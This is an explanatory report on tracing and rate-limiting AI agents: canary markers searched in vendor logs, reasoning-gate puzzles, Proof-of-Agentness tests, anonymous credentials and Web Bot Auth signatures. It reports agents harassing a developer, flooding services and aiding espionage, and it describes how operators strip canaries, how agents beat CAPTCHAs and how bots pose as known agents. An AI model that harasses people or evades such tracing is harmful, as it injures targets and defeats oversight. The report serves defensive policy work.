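1. The target reports the agent to an *authority*, such as a police force or a company that the vendor has registered for this purpose. Targets cannot request searches themselves.
2. The authority places a canary in something the agent will read, such as a reply to its email, and notes the time.
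3. The authority asks each participating vendor to search the sessions that were active around that time.
4. If a vendor finds the canary, it can warn the operator or suspend the account. Where the law allows, it can also give the account details to the authority.

A *lexical canary* is a specific string of characters, such as a random code or an invented case number, which the vendor finds by searching for an exact match. A *semantic canary* is a feature of meaning or style, such as a speaker's habit of asking rhetorical questions or the kind of organisation a web page seems to belong to. To find one, the vendor needs a classifier, a program trained to recognise such features.

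A single random string should be enough to trace a careless operator, whose agent passes whatever it reads to the model. Chocron and colleagues expect this to work on many malicious operators too, including a bitter former partner who has taken no precautions against tracing. A more determined operator may try to remove the markers before the model sees them. To counter this, Chocron and colleagues propose using features that the agent needs for its task as markers, so that removing them makes the agent perform worse.

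### The matching rule and the time window

Matching by meaning is less exact than matching a string, so the authority plants several semantic canaries at once. The vendor reports a match when it detects at least *m* of the *k* planted canaries in the same session. A higher *m* makes accidental matches rarer, but the vendor then misses more of the sessions that contain the canaries.

A longer search is also likely to produce more false matches, because their expected number is the number of sessions searched multiplied by the chance that an innocent session matches by accident.

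Suppose a vendor handles 10,000 sessions a minute (an invented figure) and the authority plants nine canaries. In one of the experiments, the classifier was set to falsely detect each canary in 0.5 per cent of conversations. If those errors are independent, about one innocent session in 1,140 will appear to contain at least two of the nine canaries, and about one in 13 million will appear to contain at least four.

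| Search window | Sessions searched | Expected false matches, *m* = 2 | Expected false matches, *m* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minute | 10,000 | 9 | 0.0008 |
| One day | 14.4 million | 12,700 | 1.1 |

With *m* = 4, a search of the right minute would almost never return an innocent customer, while a search of the whole day would return about one on average. The real numbers would probably be higher, because habits of speech tend to occur together. When a simulated operator who knew the list of possible canaries tried to remove them, the vendor still found 92 per cent of the marked conversations with *m* = 2, but only 47 per cent with the stricter *m* = 4.

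Random strings avoid this trade-off. Some of the experiments used standard identifiers with 122 random bits, which would almost never match by accident, even in a search of a whole year's logs. A short window is still useful because it makes the search less work and includes fewer of other customers' sessions.

### What the experiments found

Chocron and colleagues tested three kinds of agent under controlled conditions. For agents that talk to people, they had a model write 50 conversations for each of 42 scenarios. Half the scenarios were harmless, and the others included scams and targeted harassment. For agents that read websites, they used 10,000 archived English web pages. For agents that hack, they built 15 exercises and had an agent attempt them.

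Detection of exact strings was close to 100 per cent, with hardly any false matches, in conversations that reached the model unchanged. Detection was harder on web pages, because many agents strip a page down before passing it to the model. Strings in the visible text survived simple clean-up almost intact, and each string survived more than 60 per cent of the time when another model chose which parts of the page to keep.

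The results for semantic canaries were more mixed:

| Setting | Canaries planted (*k*) and needed (*m*) | Found, no removal attempted | Found, removal attempted | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat conversations | 20 and 7 | About 100% | Over 97% | About 1% |
| Web pages | 5 and 3 | About 100% | 82% | None of about 7,000 |
| Hacking exercises | 7 and 5 | 100% | 84% to 97% | 3.8% |

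The range in the last row depends on how much the simulated operator knew about the possible canaries. Those percentages are consistent with a sample of only 32 marked sessions, and Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the classifier's sensitivity after seeing the results. Online forums were also difficult, because long threads contain more chance resemblances. The vendor had to require 13 of 20 canaries to reduce false matches to about 1 per cent, and it then found only 73 per cent of the marked threads.

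These false-match rates are too high for a large vendor. A search of 10,000 sessions would return 100 false matches at a rate of 1 per cent, and 380 at 3.8 per cent. The web result is better, with no false matches among 7,000 pages, but the true rate could still be about one in 2,300, which would produce four in the same search. Chocron and colleagues intend the vendor's staff to review a short ranked list rather than punish anyone automatically, but a list of 100 is long, and reviewing it could mean reading the sessions of 99 or 100 innocent customers.

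The evidence that removing markers damages the agent is also uneven. In the hacking exercises, the agent succeeded in 23 of 45 attempts normally but only four of 45 when the simulated operator tried to strip out exact strings. With semantic canaries, the success rate fell less, from 42 to 31 per cent, and in some later tests with small samples it did not fall. The deterrent therefore seems real for strings that an agent needs to do its work, but remains doubtful for features of style.

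Searching for strings looks practical. Chocron and colleagues timed searches of 2,000 to 13,000 sessions. Vendors already store text as tokens, the numbered word fragments that models process, and comparing tokens was about twice as fast as searching ordinary text. The work grows with the number of sessions in the window rather than the size of the whole log, and many machines can share it. Still, 13,000 sessions would be little more than a minute's traffic for the vendor in the illustration. Semantic searches need more preparation because the vendor must keep the classifier's inputs ready for as long as an authority might ask for a search.

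### Missing logs

The method fails if the operator runs the model on private hardware, because no vendor has a log. Chocron and colleagues reply that the most capable models are mostly available only through vendors, and that even sophisticated attackers accept having to rely on them. They cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude Code for an espionage campaign against about 30 targets. This reply is more convincing for hacking than for harassment. AkiraBot used one of OpenAI's smaller models to write its tens of thousands of messages, and an agent does not need exceptional ability to fill in a booking form. The method does work when a company hosts an open-source model for its customers, and many people find using a hosted model easier than running their own.

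Tracing also depends on vendors agreeing to take part. Chocron and colleagues assume that a vendor will search honestly and will not tip off the operator, because lying would damage its reputation and expose it to legal trouble. A vendor in another country may weigh these risks differently. An authority may also have to ask several vendors, because an operator can switch between different companies' models, as MJ Rathbun's did.

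A vendor that is willing to help can search only the logs it has kept. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of developers' requests and the model's responses for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if this is reasonably necessary to protect someone from harm. If a target takes six weeks to find the right authority, the logs may already be deleted unless someone has asked OpenAI to preserve them. Approved business customers can have their content left out of these logs, which is known as *zero data retention*.

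Vendors have disagreed about how much data they need to keep. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic required businesses to accept 30 days' retention to use its most capable models. Anthropic expected customers to dislike this but considered it essential for detecting attacks spread over many requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) instead describes automated systems that look for misuse across a customer's sessions. OpenAI's staff see only the type and severity of an alert, unless the customer chooses to share more.

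Anthropic has since moved in the same direction. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, it promised eligible businesses a system that stores their logs in cloud storage they control, and zero data retention until that system is ready. Automated monitoring of this kind could in principle look for a planted marker, but neither company's announcement mentions such a search. Anthropic's design sends the alerts to the customer, which might be enough if a company's agent is misbehaving by accident, but would help little if the company meant to cause harm. These arrangements are for approved businesses, however, so they are more likely to protect the logs of a bank than those of a hobbyist or a vengeful former partner.

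### Agents that never come back

A target can plant a marker in a reply only if the agent reads replies. Some iLands agents did, and MJ Rathbun read comments on its code. But when an agent floods a target with restaurant booking confirmations, any reply goes to the restaurant, and the agent has already finished making the booking.

For such cases, Chocron and colleagues suggest placing markers where the agent is likely to go next. This could work if the agent keeps returning to the same site, but its next site would be hard to predict if it uses 500 sites once each. The researchers did not fully test this indirect method.

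The intermediary service may be able to do more than the target to help trace the agent. Chocron and colleagues allow a lexical canary to be any text the agent has already read, if it is long enough to be unique within the time window. Many booking sites show a reference number after someone submits the form. An agent that reads this page normally passes the number to its model, which puts it in the vendor's log. After a complaint, the restaurant could give the authority the number and the time, without having planted any text.

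This would require the restaurant to record which number went with which request. It would also find nothing if an ordinary script had submitted the form, as may well have happened in the Zendesk floods.

### What a match proves

A match shows that an agent using a certain account read the marker, but not that this agent did the harm. It is strong evidence that the agent did if the authority put a unique marker in a private reply to the offending agent, but weak evidence if the marker was on a public page that many agents could have read. Even a marker in a private reply can lead to an innocent person, for example if the target's own AI email assistant also reads it.

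The account in the vendor's logs may not belong to the agent's operator. Anthropic says that some attempted misuse involves stolen business credentials. If a platform runs thousands of users' agents through one account, the vendor can identify only the platform, which must then check its own records to find the user.

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which proposes an identity system for agents in China, argues that only a reliable path from a harmful action to a specific legal person carries legal force. Preventive measures do not provide such a path, and some harm always gets past them. The paper adds that the person identified may be a front for somebody else. A match is therefore a good reason to investigate an account holder, but not enough to punish one.

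### Searching many people's sessions to find one

To find one account, the vendor has to search the sessions of people who have done nothing wrong. EFF, a digital rights group, points out that people ask chatbots about abortion pills, protests and escaping an abusive relationship. Checking these sessions for a random string reveals almost nothing about them. A semantic search is more intrusive, because a classifier has to assess the content of every session in the period searched and staff may read the closest matches.

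Police have already used a similar search. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) describes an American investigation into websites that hosted child sexual abuse material. The suspected administrator told an undercover agent about his ChatGPT use and shared some prompts and answers. The government then obtained a warrant ordering OpenAI to identify the account, and OpenAI apparently complied. The case suggests that at least one vendor can find an account from the words in its log, although the investigators did not plant the text.

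Pfefferkorn thought this warrant was properly limited because the prompts and long answers were so distinctive that they almost certainly came from one person. She worried more about later warrants that might ask for everyone who had entered a common phrase. OpenAI's policy requires a request to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue". A request based on a random string seen by only one agent arguably meets this requirement, but one based on a set of semantic canaries that produces a list of candidates does not.

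The number of searches could also grow quickly, as happened with *geofence warrants*, which police use to find everyone whose phone was near a certain place at a certain time. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, notes that they came to make up more than a quarter of the warrants Google received in the United States. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer answer them. A vendor that tired of marker searches could similarly avoid them by keeping less data.

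In the same article, Pfefferkorn argues that American law requires the government to get a warrant for prompts and responses. It is less clear whether a warrant could authorise a search through many customers' sessions. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that the Supreme Court decided in June 2026 that police conduct a search when they obtain geofence location data from Google, even for a short period. The court left open whether the warrant in that case was valid. Lawyers on a panel described by Perkins Coie thought that courts might accept narrow demands for AI conversations more readily than broad keyword or geofence warrants. A demand limited to a unique string and a window of a few minutes would be about as narrow as possible.

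### Protecting critics from the search power

Authorities could use the same power to unmask someone who has merely annoyed them. An anonymous critic might use an agent to publish posts or answer readers, and a marker in a reply could lead an official to the critic's account. A marker on a public page could identify everyone whose agent had read it. Chocron and colleagues recognise the danger of surveillance and retaliation. They would accept requests only from registered authorities with a proper reason, keep records for auditors, and have the vendor review each request before it discloses a name.

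These safeguards should stop a private individual from tracing an enemy, but they offer less protection against a government. A police force could register, and the ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement was working against dissidents. Pfefferkorn asks whether OpenAI would resist a warrant for prompts about protests or other activity that the US Constitution protects. Registration would identify who made such a request but would not show whether it was justified. An independent judge would have to decide whether the agent had done something unlawful, and whether the marker was likely to reach anyone else.

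EFF wants AI companies to fight bulk orders in court, publish the number of demands they receive, and tell users before handing over their data. Telling users conflicts with the assumption that vendors will keep investigations secret from operators. Secrecy makes sense if the operator might destroy evidence, but it prevents a wrongly identified person from objecting in time. A court could allow a short delay in serious cases and otherwise require notice.

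Tracing does protect privacy better than requiring every agent to declare its operator in advance, because operators stay anonymous until somebody complains. In many cases they could remain anonymous even then. A vendor that found the right account could forward the complaint, ask the operator to stop the agent, and suspend the account if the operator did not. This would have suited Shambaugh, who had asked for the agent to be shut down.

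## Rationing automated requests: puzzles, agent tests and anonymous credentials

Tracing an agent starts only after somebody has complained. A service can instead limit requests, or make them harder to send, before it acts on them. Websites have long used CAPTCHA for this, but it is now much less effective at keeping software out. Researchers have proposed three replacements that ration requests without trying to exclude every program.

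One way to compare them is by what each unwanted message would cost a determined sender and what a single request would cost an ordinary user. Payer and Wüest estimate that 1,000 unwanted emails take up about 38 dollars' worth of the recipient's time. By that estimate, the sender would have to pay nearly four cents a message to lose as much.

### Why CAPTCHA no longer separates people from software

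CAPTCHA was weak even before software could solve it, because people would solve the tests for money. Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, notes that by 2010 they charged as little as one dollar per thousand. Keeping up the 2016 flood by hand would have taken about 170 people, who at that price would have cost about a dollar a minute in total.

Software has since become good at many of the tests. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, found that leading models solved a simple picture puzzle every time and a harder one, completing a row in a grid, 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Song, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HLL*, tested eight models on ten kinds of CAPTCHA. Claude Opus 4.6 had an average success rate of 90 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 9.4 per cent for the weakest model. All the models did worse on some kinds than on others, and success rates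 fell when the page was cluttered or the test also checked how the agent had moved and clicked.

These failures leave some room for better tests. Liu and colleagues designed 27 new kinds of puzzle that people nearly always solved and agents solved less than 10 per cent of the time. But the agents used models from around the start of 2026, and newer ones may do better. Porcelli cites a study in which a solver that learns from experience recovered from each new defence within months. Puzzles have also become harder for people.

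Even a perfect CAPTCHA would now be a problem for some businesses, because it would block all software. A restaurant, for example, may be happy to take a booking from a customer's agent.

### Reasoning gates: making the agent spend computation

*Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) proposes that services limit agents by setting them word puzzles that take a lot of reasoning to solve and almost none to check. To reason about a puzzle, an agent's model has to generate tokens, which takes time and costs its operator money.

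To make a puzzle, the service picks a random word and some academic subjects, and a language model writes a clue for each letter of the word. In one easy puzzle, the clues include the ancient epic about the siege of Troy (the *Iliad*) and the layering of social classes (stratification), and the initials of the five answers spell "isles". Harder puzzles have more clues from a wider range of subjects. The service prepares puzzles in advance and stores the solutions, so it only has to compare two words to check an answer. An agent that solves enough puzzles gets access.

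On the hardest puzzles, one model used about 4,900 tokens to write the challenges for a session, and DeepSeek R1, the least efficient solver, used about 46,000 to answer them. Kumar and colleagues put the ratio of solving tokens to writing tokens at 9.2 to 1. The average ratio was 6.4 to 1 for models that reason at length before answering and 5.2 to 1 for others.

If a million tokens cost one dollar (an invented round figure), 46,000 tokens would cost 4.6 cents. A thousand messages would cost the sender up to 46 dollars, slightly more than the recipient's estimated loss. AkiraBot's 80,000 messages would have cost up to 3,680 dollars, enough to matter to a spammer who expects few replies. Someone with a grudge might still pay 46 dollars to harass one person.

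The service also uses tokens, about one for every six that the agent uses, at the average ratio for reasoning models. Kumar and colleagues accept that this is expensive for small providers and suggest that large companies could supply the puzzles as a service. They also acknowledge that the scheme deliberately increases energy use.

The gates are much harder for people than for agents. In a small test, agents using a web browser gained access in all ten attempts, taking about two and a half or five minutes on average, depending on the model. Agents with a direct connection to the service took 30 seconds or less. Of ten people, two succeeded without internet access and six with it, taking about 11 minutes. Kumar and colleagues count the difficulty for people as a strength, because a sender cannot cheaply hire people to solve the puzzles.

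It also means a restaurant could not put such a gate in front of every customer. Kumar and colleagues would let people without agents log in instead, but a help desk often has to serve people who cannot log in. Agents that use cheaper models would also have trouble. On puzzles of mixed difficulty, OpenAI's o3 answered 61 per cent correctly, compared with 28 per cent for Google's Gemma 3. The service can set easier puzzles to admit weaker agents, but that also reduces the work needed to send a flood of requests.

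### Proof-of-Agentness: refusing cheap scripts

Xu and Li (2026), in *Proof-of-Agentness*, consider services that welcome agents but not simple scripts. Earlier tests for agents set tasks that are hard for people and easy for machines, but *aCAPTCHA* (2026) points out that an ordinary script can often pass them too. Xu and Li instead test whether a language model is taking part in the interaction.

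The service fills a prepared template with random facts to produce a report of about 800 words, then asks a question about it. In one example, the report describes laboratory measurements of several substances, and the client must say which of two receptors had the higher value. The service computes the answer from its own record of the facts and compares it with the client's, without using a language model. Each test takes the service about a third of a millisecond.

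Eight models answered 96.5 per cent of the questions correctly, with the worst at 85 per cent. They used an average of 1,647 tokens, and the typical response took between 1.4 and 6.1 seconds. Two simple scripts scored 21 and 4 per cent.

A script that passes one test in five is still a problem if the service allows repeated attempts. Xu and Li suggest removing questions that simple programs can solve. The service could also require three correct answers in a row, which would reduce that script's chance of passing to about 1 per cent if its successes are independent. But a typical model's chance would fall to about 90 per cent, and honest agents would have to pass three tests instead of one.

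Xu and Li also tried to recognise agents from their behaviour, such as how they click and how long they pause, which would make the test unnecessary. Four classifiers averaged 95.8 per cent accuracy at telling people, scripts and agents apart on a shopping site. The result is promising, but only 24 of the 600 test visits came from people. A script that imitates an agent's behaviour might also pass as one without using a model.

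At the same invented token price, one test costs about 0.16 cents, or $1.65 for a thousand messages. That might discourage someone running a free script, but hardly anyone who already pays for an agent. Xu and Li acknowledge that malicious agents can pass, and that a client may use a model to pass the test and a script for everything afterwards. If one test covers 100 requests, the added cost of a thousand messages falls to about two cents. More frequent tests would prevent this but burden honest agents.

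The definition of participation is also broad. A model only has to write a response, so AkiraBot would qualify even though it was not an agent. Proof-of-Agentness could help against floods like Zendesk's if scripts caused them, but it does not show whether an agent's operator means well.

### Anonymous credentials: a quota without a name

A service can enforce a quota without making each request hard to send. An *issuer* can give every user a fixed number of tokens, and the service can require one with each request. (These tokens are digital tickets, not the word fragments that models process.) The difficulty is preventing people from forging or reusing tokens without letting anyone track where people use them.

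Privacy Pass, a set of internet standards from 2024, does this with a *blind signature*. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains how it could work for agents:

1. The user logs in to an AI platform, which vouches for the user and enforces a limit, such as 100 tokens an hour.
2. The user's software creates a random number, disguises it and sends it to the issuer.
3. The issuer signs the disguised number without being able to read it.
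4. The software removes the disguise, leaving a valid signature on the original number. The number and signature together form a token.
5. The service checks the signature and confirms that it has not seen the number before. It then accepts the request.

In the simplest version, the issuer publishes two numbers, *N* and *e*, and keeps a third, *d*, secret. All arithmetic uses remainders after division by *N*. To get a signature on a number *m*, the software picks a random *r* and sends *m* × *r*ᵉ. The issuer raises this to the power *d*, which gives *m*ᵈ × *r*, and the software divides by *r* to get the signature *m*ᵈ. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power *e*, which gives *m*. The issuer sees only the disguised number, which could hide any value of *m*, so it cannot recognise the token later.

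This would suit some of the help desk customers who objected to Zendesk's email verification. A person locked out of their email could use a token to open a support request without logging in or clicking an emailed link. The user's software would do everything as long as the user stayed within the quota.

Because the credentials are anonymous, a service that receives a complaint about a message has only a random number that nobody can trace, and it cannot block whoever sent the message. For this reason, the IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), which proposes anonymous credentials for agents, rules out lists of banned agents and audits of agents' behaviour. An agent running on its owner's hardware has no AI platform to vouch for it, so it would need another way to obtain tokens.

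### A standard that lost its privacy guarantee

Cloudflare and Apple already use Privacy Pass, mostly to show that a visitor has solved a challenge or has a genuine device. The basic version requires the issuer to sign every token separately. Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC) would let the issuer sign once, and the user's software could then produce a fixed number of tokens that nobody could link to one another.

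The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, took up ARC in October 2025. Its working group abandoned the protocol in July 2026, according to the history of Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (2026). The group had not found an attractive version that would keep tokens unlinkable even by someone with a quantum computer.

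The basic version has that protection. Patton (2026), in *Late binding with PQ privacy*, explains that a quantum computer could forge this version's tokens but could not link old ones to the people who received them, because the disguise does not depend on a hard calculation. Forgery becomes a problem only once such a computer exists, which Patton thinks could be as early as 2029. If a quantum computer could link tokens to people, that would matter now, because someone could record tokens today and link them later.

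A related scheme, Anonymous Credit Tokens, gives the user a balance that the service reduces with each request. The service then issues a new credential for the remaining balance, which gives it a chance to respond to bad behaviour. *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Meunier, 2026) is an individual draft published in March and is not a standard. Services can use basic Privacy Pass now, but the version best suited to limiting agents has no agreed standard.

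### When one sender has many identities

A quota of *k* requests per credential limits a flood only if the sender cannot easily get more credentials. The quota's scope also matters. ARC's design lets a user spend up to *k* tokens at each website, which protects the websites but leaves the recipient with the same *N* times *r* problem as the help desks.

A sender with *A* credentials, each good for *k* requests a day at each of *N* services, can make up to *A* × *k* × *N* requests a day. One credential with a quota of ten at each of 300 services allows 3,000 requests a day. Sharing the quota across all the services would reduce that to ten, but a sender with 100 credentials could still make 1,000.

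Basic Privacy Pass tokens come closer to an overall limit, because software that follows the protocol uses each one only once. However, each site checks only its own list of used tokens. As Porcelli notes, an operator who doesn't mind sites linking their software's visits could have it present the same token at several of them. The sites could prevent this with a shared list, which would contain random numbers rather than names. But every service would then have to check the list before acting, and whoever ran it would see when and where people used tokens.

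An overall quota also has to cover everything an honest person does. If people needed a token to read each website, the quota might have to be in the hundreds, which is enough for a flood. The quota could be much smaller if services required tokens only for forms that contact somebody.

Computer scientists call the use of many false identities a *Sybil attack*. John Douceur showed in 2002 that such attacks are always possible unless a central authority certifies identities. An account with an AI platform is a weak substitute, since one person can open accounts with several platforms or under several names. Mozilla and Cloudflare are working on browser credentials based on things harder to get in bulk, such as a subscription or a phone number. Porcelli objects that these cost an attacker no more than they cost an ordinary user.

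Porcelli would instead base the tokens on the digital identity that EU countries must offer their residents by the end of 2026. An issuer would check this identity and grant *k* tokens per period, and a token would show a website only that a person had vouched for the visitor. If a site accepted tokens from three issuers that each granted ten, one person could start at most 30 sessions there per period. This limit holds only if the issuers are honest and each person has a single pseudonym with each issuer. Current digital wallets do not enforce the second condition, because users can delete a pseudonym and get another. The scheme also excludes anyone without such a wallet.

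Even a strict limit of one identity per person would not stop people from renting theirs out. Idena used live tests to confirm that each account belonged to a different person, but 23 groups or individuals controlled at least about 40 per cent of its accounts by May 2022, and some of them paid participants for access. A quota makes each rented identity less useful, but a sender with enough money can rent more.

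### What a thousand messages would cost

The table compares the added cost of sending 1,000 unwanted messages in a day. It uses the same token price as before. It also assumes that 300 services are available and that a credential costs five dollars and allows ten requests a day. These prices are invented, so the differences matter more than the exact amounts.

| Method | Determined sender, 1,000 messages | Ordinary user, one request |
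|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA, at the 2010 price for human solvers | $1 | A little time and effort |
| Reasoning gates, hardest puzzles | Up to $46 | Up to 4.6 cents with an agent; about 11 minutes by hand, often without success |
| Proof-of-Agentness, tested every time | $1.65 | 0.16 cents and a few seconds |
| Proof-of-Agentness, tested every 100 requests | 2 cents | Almost nothing on average |
| Credential with a quota at each service | $5 | Nothing extra within the quota |
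| Credential with one quota across all services | $500 | Nothing extra, but the quota may run out |

Only the hardest reasoning gates and the overall quota cost the sender more than the recipient's estimated loss of 38 dollars. The quota is much easier on ordinary users, who need one credential while the sender needs 100. But if the sender could buy credentials for five cents each, the cost would fall from 500 dollars to five, which would undo most of the benefit of counting across services.

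### The recipient who never visits the site

All three methods check whoever makes the request, and none requires consent from the person who receives the resulting message. A sender who passes can still enter somebody else's address, so the recipient benefits only if the sender gives up or runs out of quota.

This could reduce a flood of thousands of messages but would not prevent a lone threatening delivery. It also would not have stopped the agents from AI Village and iLands, which used their own email accounts and did not have to fill in a form.

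In 1992, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed requiring a small computation from the sender of each email. In a reflected flood, the shop or help desk sends the email, so it would have to do the computation. That might give it a reason to check addresses, but if 500 businesses each sent one message, none would notice the extra work. A limit on messages to each recipient, like Mailchimp's, would protect that person more directly, and a platform could use it alongside any of the three methods.

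## Signed requests, agent IDs and delegated authority

A restaurant that takes a booking from an AI agent may later want to know whose agent it was, to pass on a complaint or refuse the next request. Anonymous tokens are designed to make this impossible. Other proposals would identify the agent, either by naming the company that runs the software or by linking the agent to the person who instructed it.

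### Names that anyone can copy

Websites mostly recognise automated visitors by the network address a request comes from and by the *User-Agent*, a line of text in which a program gives its name. Anyone can copy a name, and although addresses are harder to fake on the web, many agents run on rented machines whose addresses can change or be shared. Nottingham (2026), in *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots*, points out that a bot loses the reputation it had built up when its address changes. A website may also block an agent because of something another customer did from the same address.

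*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, found that only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically. Seven agents published a stable name and a list of IP addresses for websites to check. Six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. Twenty-one had no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with an AI.

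Radware's alert *The AI Identity Dilemma* (2025) states with "high confidence" that malicious actors are building and using bots that pose as agents from well-known AI companies. Websites used to let trusted bots read pages but not submit anything. An agent that books hotels has to submit forms, so a site that welcomes such agents must relax this rule, and a bot that convincingly poses as one gets the same permission. Radware sells defences against bots, and its alert neither counts incidents nor describes a particular case. The alert argues well that impersonation is easy and worthwhile for attackers, but offers little evidence of how common it is.

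For the target of a flood, a false name would also send complaints to the wrong company.

### One signed request

Web Bot Auth would replace these names with signatures that a website can check. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the protocol, which an IETF working group adopted as its own draft in September 2026. Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for Google. If a customer asks an agent to book a table, the request would go as follows:

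1. In advance, the agent's company creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a *key directory*, a small file at a fixed address on its website.
2. When the agent is ready to contact the restaurant's site, its software writes a short text. This contains the site's name, the address of the key directory, the times when the signature starts and stops being valid, and a fingerprint of the public key. The software signs the text with the private key.
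3. The agent sends its request with three extra lines, or headers. *Signature* contains the signature, *Signature-Input* lists what it covers, and *Signature-Agent* gives the address of the key directory.
4. The restaurant's server fetches the directory over an encrypted connection, unless it already has a recent copy, and finds the key with the matching fingerprint.
5. The server reconstructs the text from the request it received and uses the public key to check the signature. If anyone has altered a part that the signature covers, the check fails.

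The arithmetic can be the same as for blind signatures, but without the step that disguises the text. In simplified form, the agent's software reduces the text to a number *h* and raises it to the secret power *d*. The server computes *h* from the text independently, then checks that raising the software's result to the public power *e* gives the same number.

The restaurant and the agent's company do not need any earlier contact or a shared password. A firm that handles the site's traffic can also check the signed requests, so a small restaurant would not have to install anything.

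Meunier and Major distinguish three results. A request may be *verified*, *invalid* because a check failed, or *unverified* because the server could not get the information it needed, for example while the directory was offline. They advise websites not to treat an unverified request as either trustworthy or fraudulent. A website also cannot infer anything about who sent a request from a missing signature, since most web requests are unsigned.

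Step 4, like a sign-up form, makes a server contact an address that a stranger has supplied. Without precautions, false requests could make many servers send unwanted traffic to someone else's website. The draft therefore tells servers not to follow redirects and advises them to limit how much they download and how long they wait. They should also combine simultaneous lookups of the same directory and may remember a failed lookup for up to five minutes.

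### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature proves that somebody with a key from that directory signed the text. According to Meunier and Major, it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request.

If iLands had signed its agents' web requests, the administrators of Mastodon servers could have confirmed where the repeated registrations came from. They could then have blocked or limited all the company's agents with one rule, whatever network addresses the agents used. But they would not have learned which user had created an agent, or whether that user wanted it to register.

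A website learns even less from a signature from an unfamiliar domain. An operator can publish keys on a domain registered the same day, and the signature will pass the same check as Google's. If websites block that domain, the operator can move to another. The protocol isn't designed to prevent this, because it is meant for honest agents whose operators want websites to recognise them.

When an agent submits a web form, the required parts of its signature do not cover the body of the request, which normally contains everything the agent typed, including a stranger's email address. The agent can also include and sign a *digest*, a short fingerprint of the body's contents, but this is optional. Meunier and Major explain that most automated traffic only reads pages, and that a compulsory digest would make agents hold data in memory that they could otherwise send as they went along.

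After a complaint, a restaurant could therefore prove that a company's agent had signed a request to its site, but not that the agent had entered this address. It would have to rely on its own records to show that, and the agent's company might dispute them. The protocol lets a website ask for a signature that covers more of the request, and a service whose forms send messages to other people has good reason to ask for one.

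A signature that covers only a few parts of a request is also easier to misuse. Someone who obtains the signed request can reuse its signature on the same website until it expires, possibly for a different page. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours and encourages agents to include the page and the type of request in what they sign.

A company cannot revoke a key immediately. If its private key is stolen, it can remove the matching public key from its directory, but servers may continue to accept the stolen key until their copies of the directory expire. In the draft's example, they may keep a copy for a day.

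### An agent card with contact details

A restaurant that has verified a signature knows a web address, but may still not know where to send a complaint. Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, propose an *agent card*, a file in which the agent's company describes the agent. It can include:

- the agent's name, a page about it and contact addresses
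- where to find its public keys
- whether it acts on a user's request or scans websites by itself
- its purpose and the kind of content it looks for
- how many requests a website should expect, and how the website can slow it down

The contact address would probably be the most useful item on the card after a careless mistake. Shambaugh had to appeal publicly for MJ Rathbun's operator to come forward. With a card, he could have reached the operator directly, provided the operator had filled it in honestly and read the mail.

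The expected request rate would help less against flooding. The draft's example is an average of 10 requests a second, or 36,000 an hour, with a maximum of 100 a second. These figures help a website prepare for a program that reads thousands of its pages. A flood spread over hundreds of help desks may involve only a few requests an hour to each, so an agent could take part while staying far below its stated rate. The card has no field for how many messages an agent may cause services to send to one person.

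The proposal is an unfinished individual draft. Nearly every field is optional, the format for request rates is undecided, and the privacy section so far contains only advice to registries about their access logs. Guerreiro and colleagues warn that malicious actors may publish somebody else's details, and they require websites to check any signatures on a card. Websites can use a signature to verify who published the card, but not whether its stated purpose is true.

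They also describe registries, which are lists of cards that websites can consult. A registry's operator may notify websites when it removes an agent. This could warn websites sooner than if they waited for their copies of a key directory to expire, but somebody would have to decide which agents to remove.

### Signing before the standard is ready

Companies have begun to use the protocol before there is a final standard. Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory* reports that OpenAI signs its agent's requests and that Amazon's browser service for agents does so by default. It also reports that Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai, which handle traffic for other companies' websites, check signatures.

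Google is more cautious and still calls its own use of Web Bot Auth an experiment, though it published instructions for websites in May 2026, according to its *Changelog*. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* says that only some Google-Agent requests are signed and tells websites to keep checking network addresses too. A website that rejected all unsigned agent requests would therefore block some from Google-Agent.

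Google also suggests that a website that needs to respond quickly could answer a request first and check the signature afterwards, applying any penalty to later requests. This is reasonable for a page that an agent only reads, but not for a form that sends an email, because the message will already have gone by the time the signature is checked.

The standard is behind schedule. The working group began in October 2025. IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* gives the target for sending the group's main specifications to the IESG for approval as April 2026. The group's first draft of the protocol appeared five months after that date. Some agents still send the Signature-Agent header in an older format, which the current draft lets websites accept.

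Signed requests could still be adopted faster than source address validation, for which internet providers paid for filters that protected other people's networks. A company that signs its agents' requests may benefit itself, because websites may admit agents they can recognise. Firms that check signatures can also do so for many websites at once.

### Identifying the responsible person

The working group's charter excludes authentication of the person using an agent. An agent and a remote browser can both sign the same request, but the browser's signature shows only that the browser passed on a request the agent had signed. It does not prove that anyone gave permission. Meunier and Major leave delegation to a separate specification.

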